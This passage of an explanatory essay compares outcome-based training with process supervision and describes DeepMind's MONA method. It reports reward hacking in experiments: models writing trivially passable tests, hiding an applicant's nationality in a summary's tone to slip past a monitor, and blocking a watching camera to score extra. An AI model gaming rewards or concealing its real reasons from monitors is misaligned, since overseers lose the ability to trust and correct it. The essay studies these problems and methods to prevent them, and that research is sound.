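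Auditors also can't tell what the AI already knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that says it is unsure about laser safety rules and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. If the AI already knows the rules, the purchase wastes money, but the request looks conscientious. Finally, auditors will reject good ideas that they don't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first mistook a brilliant move by the program for a blunder.

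Byrnes's argument is about a future type of AI that learns by planning and trial and error, somewhat as people do. He warns that the argument may not apply to language models, and he thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023.

In mathematics, there was some evidence that judging an AI's reasoning could improve its results rather than worsen them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a reward model trained on judgments of each step with one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. When each had to pick the best of many solutions, the first picked a correct one more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. But an evaluator can check a line of algebra with near certainty, and OpenAI did not know whether the result would carry over to other subjects. Even in mathematics, it has not held up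 everywhere. When DeepSeek described its R1 model in January 2025, it reported good results from rewarding correct final answers and listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

Outcomes in mathematics come quickly, so a developer can switch to the other method as soon as it works better. With factories, the developer can't compare the two methods for years. Byrnes's point about context is less serious for a single piece of advice, because an evaluator can read the whole argument for a factory in an afternoon. It becomes more serious if the owner has the AI manage her planning all year, with hundreds of small steps that make sense only together.

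### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts what the AI does at step i to raise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

which is the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later ones. MONA raises only

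rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on.

Suppose an AI first surveys the demand for the owner's products and then recommends for or against building a factory. Ordinary training also credits the survey with whatever reward the recommendation receives, so the AI could learn to write surveys that make its recommendations look good. Under MONA, the reward for the survey depends only on how valuable the overseer thinks it is.

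Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that the overseer may use forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research to form that opinion. But the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the AI acted.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third took place on a small grid.

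| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and programs that failed better tests | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide from the summary alone | Nearly perfect decisions, based on the applicant's nationality | About 70% correct decisions, without using nationality |
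| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

Both methods used the same feedback on each step. They differed only in whether a step also earned credit for later rewards.

The loan task is the closest to business advice. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model was supposed to leave nationality out of its summary, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it encoded nationality in the summary's tone. It praised the low debts of a Welsh applicant who earned slightly more than she spent, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little left over. The model then based its decision on the tone.

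Auditors who read only the reasoning could miss this pattern. Each summary looked sensible by itself, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality and nothing else. A developer that trains on results while also rewarding presentable reasoning could sell an AI whose stated reasons are not its real ones. An auditor would need to know how the developer trained the AI, or run the same kind of test.

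A developer using MONA also cannot safely improve the overseer's approval by letting it depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, approval was based on whether a fixed copy of the model went on to make the correct decision, and the hidden nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues do mention a proposal by Liang and others (2025) to reduce flattery by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI's advice, but they consider it safer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

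Those other means are necessary because MONA prevents only tricks that take at least two steps. It can't stop an AI from giving one flattering answer that its overseer approves, so it doesn't protect the owner if she just asks one question about her factory and gets one reply. MONA would matter more if the AI also gathered the evidence, wrote the business plan and reported on its own progress.

MONA also limits performance because it rules out strategies that the overseer would not have approved in advance, including good ones like AlphaGo's move. Almost by definition, it achieves less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for AI far more capable than people, and do not recommend it for current systems, in which they see little harm from such tricks.

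A reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted the method if it worked so well. A co-author of the paper declined to speculate about companies, but doubted that any AI lab was competent enough to have adopted every useful idea. He also repeated that measured reward would often be lower with the method. For a developer that sells by ratings, that reward may be what attracts customers.

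A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), suggests that the quality of the overseer matters a great deal. In the original data on the camera task, the ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent, whose overseer had perfect foresight, did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced that overseer with simple statistical models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

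This is weak evidence, as Heath says. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results come from a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Longer training might produce a capable and honest agent, or one that cheats.

### Who gives the approval

MONA's formula does not specify the overseer. If the overseer is a customer who taps a thumbs-up after skimming the answer, the formula describes approval-optimized AI. Process supervision differs from approval optimization only if the evaluator takes more care than a customer would and gains nothing from the sale.

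If an expert spent ten hours on each of the 20,000 answers, at $100 an hour, the review would cost $20 million, or $200 per client instead of $30. The extra accuracy is worth much more than that to the owner. But she can't see how long the experts spent, so a developer that cuts the review to five minutes per answer can charge less and make the same claims about its training.

Evaluators whose pay or jobs depend on sales or customer ratings are a problem even if they have plenty of time. A developer might pay them a bonus when clients renew, or keep only those whose approved answers get good ratings. Either way, they would come to approve what customers like, and the process-supervised system would gradually become optimized for customer approval.

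In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that environmental auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

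The factory owner can't check for himself whether an AI was "trained on approved reasoning," just as a shopper can't check whether eggs are organic. An outside inspector can check that claim, and much sooner than the quality of the AI's advice. Before the AI goes on sale, the inspector could read the evaluators' instructions, find out how the developer pays them, and have other experts repeat a sample of their reviews. He could also plant errors in some of the answers and measure how many the evaluators caught.
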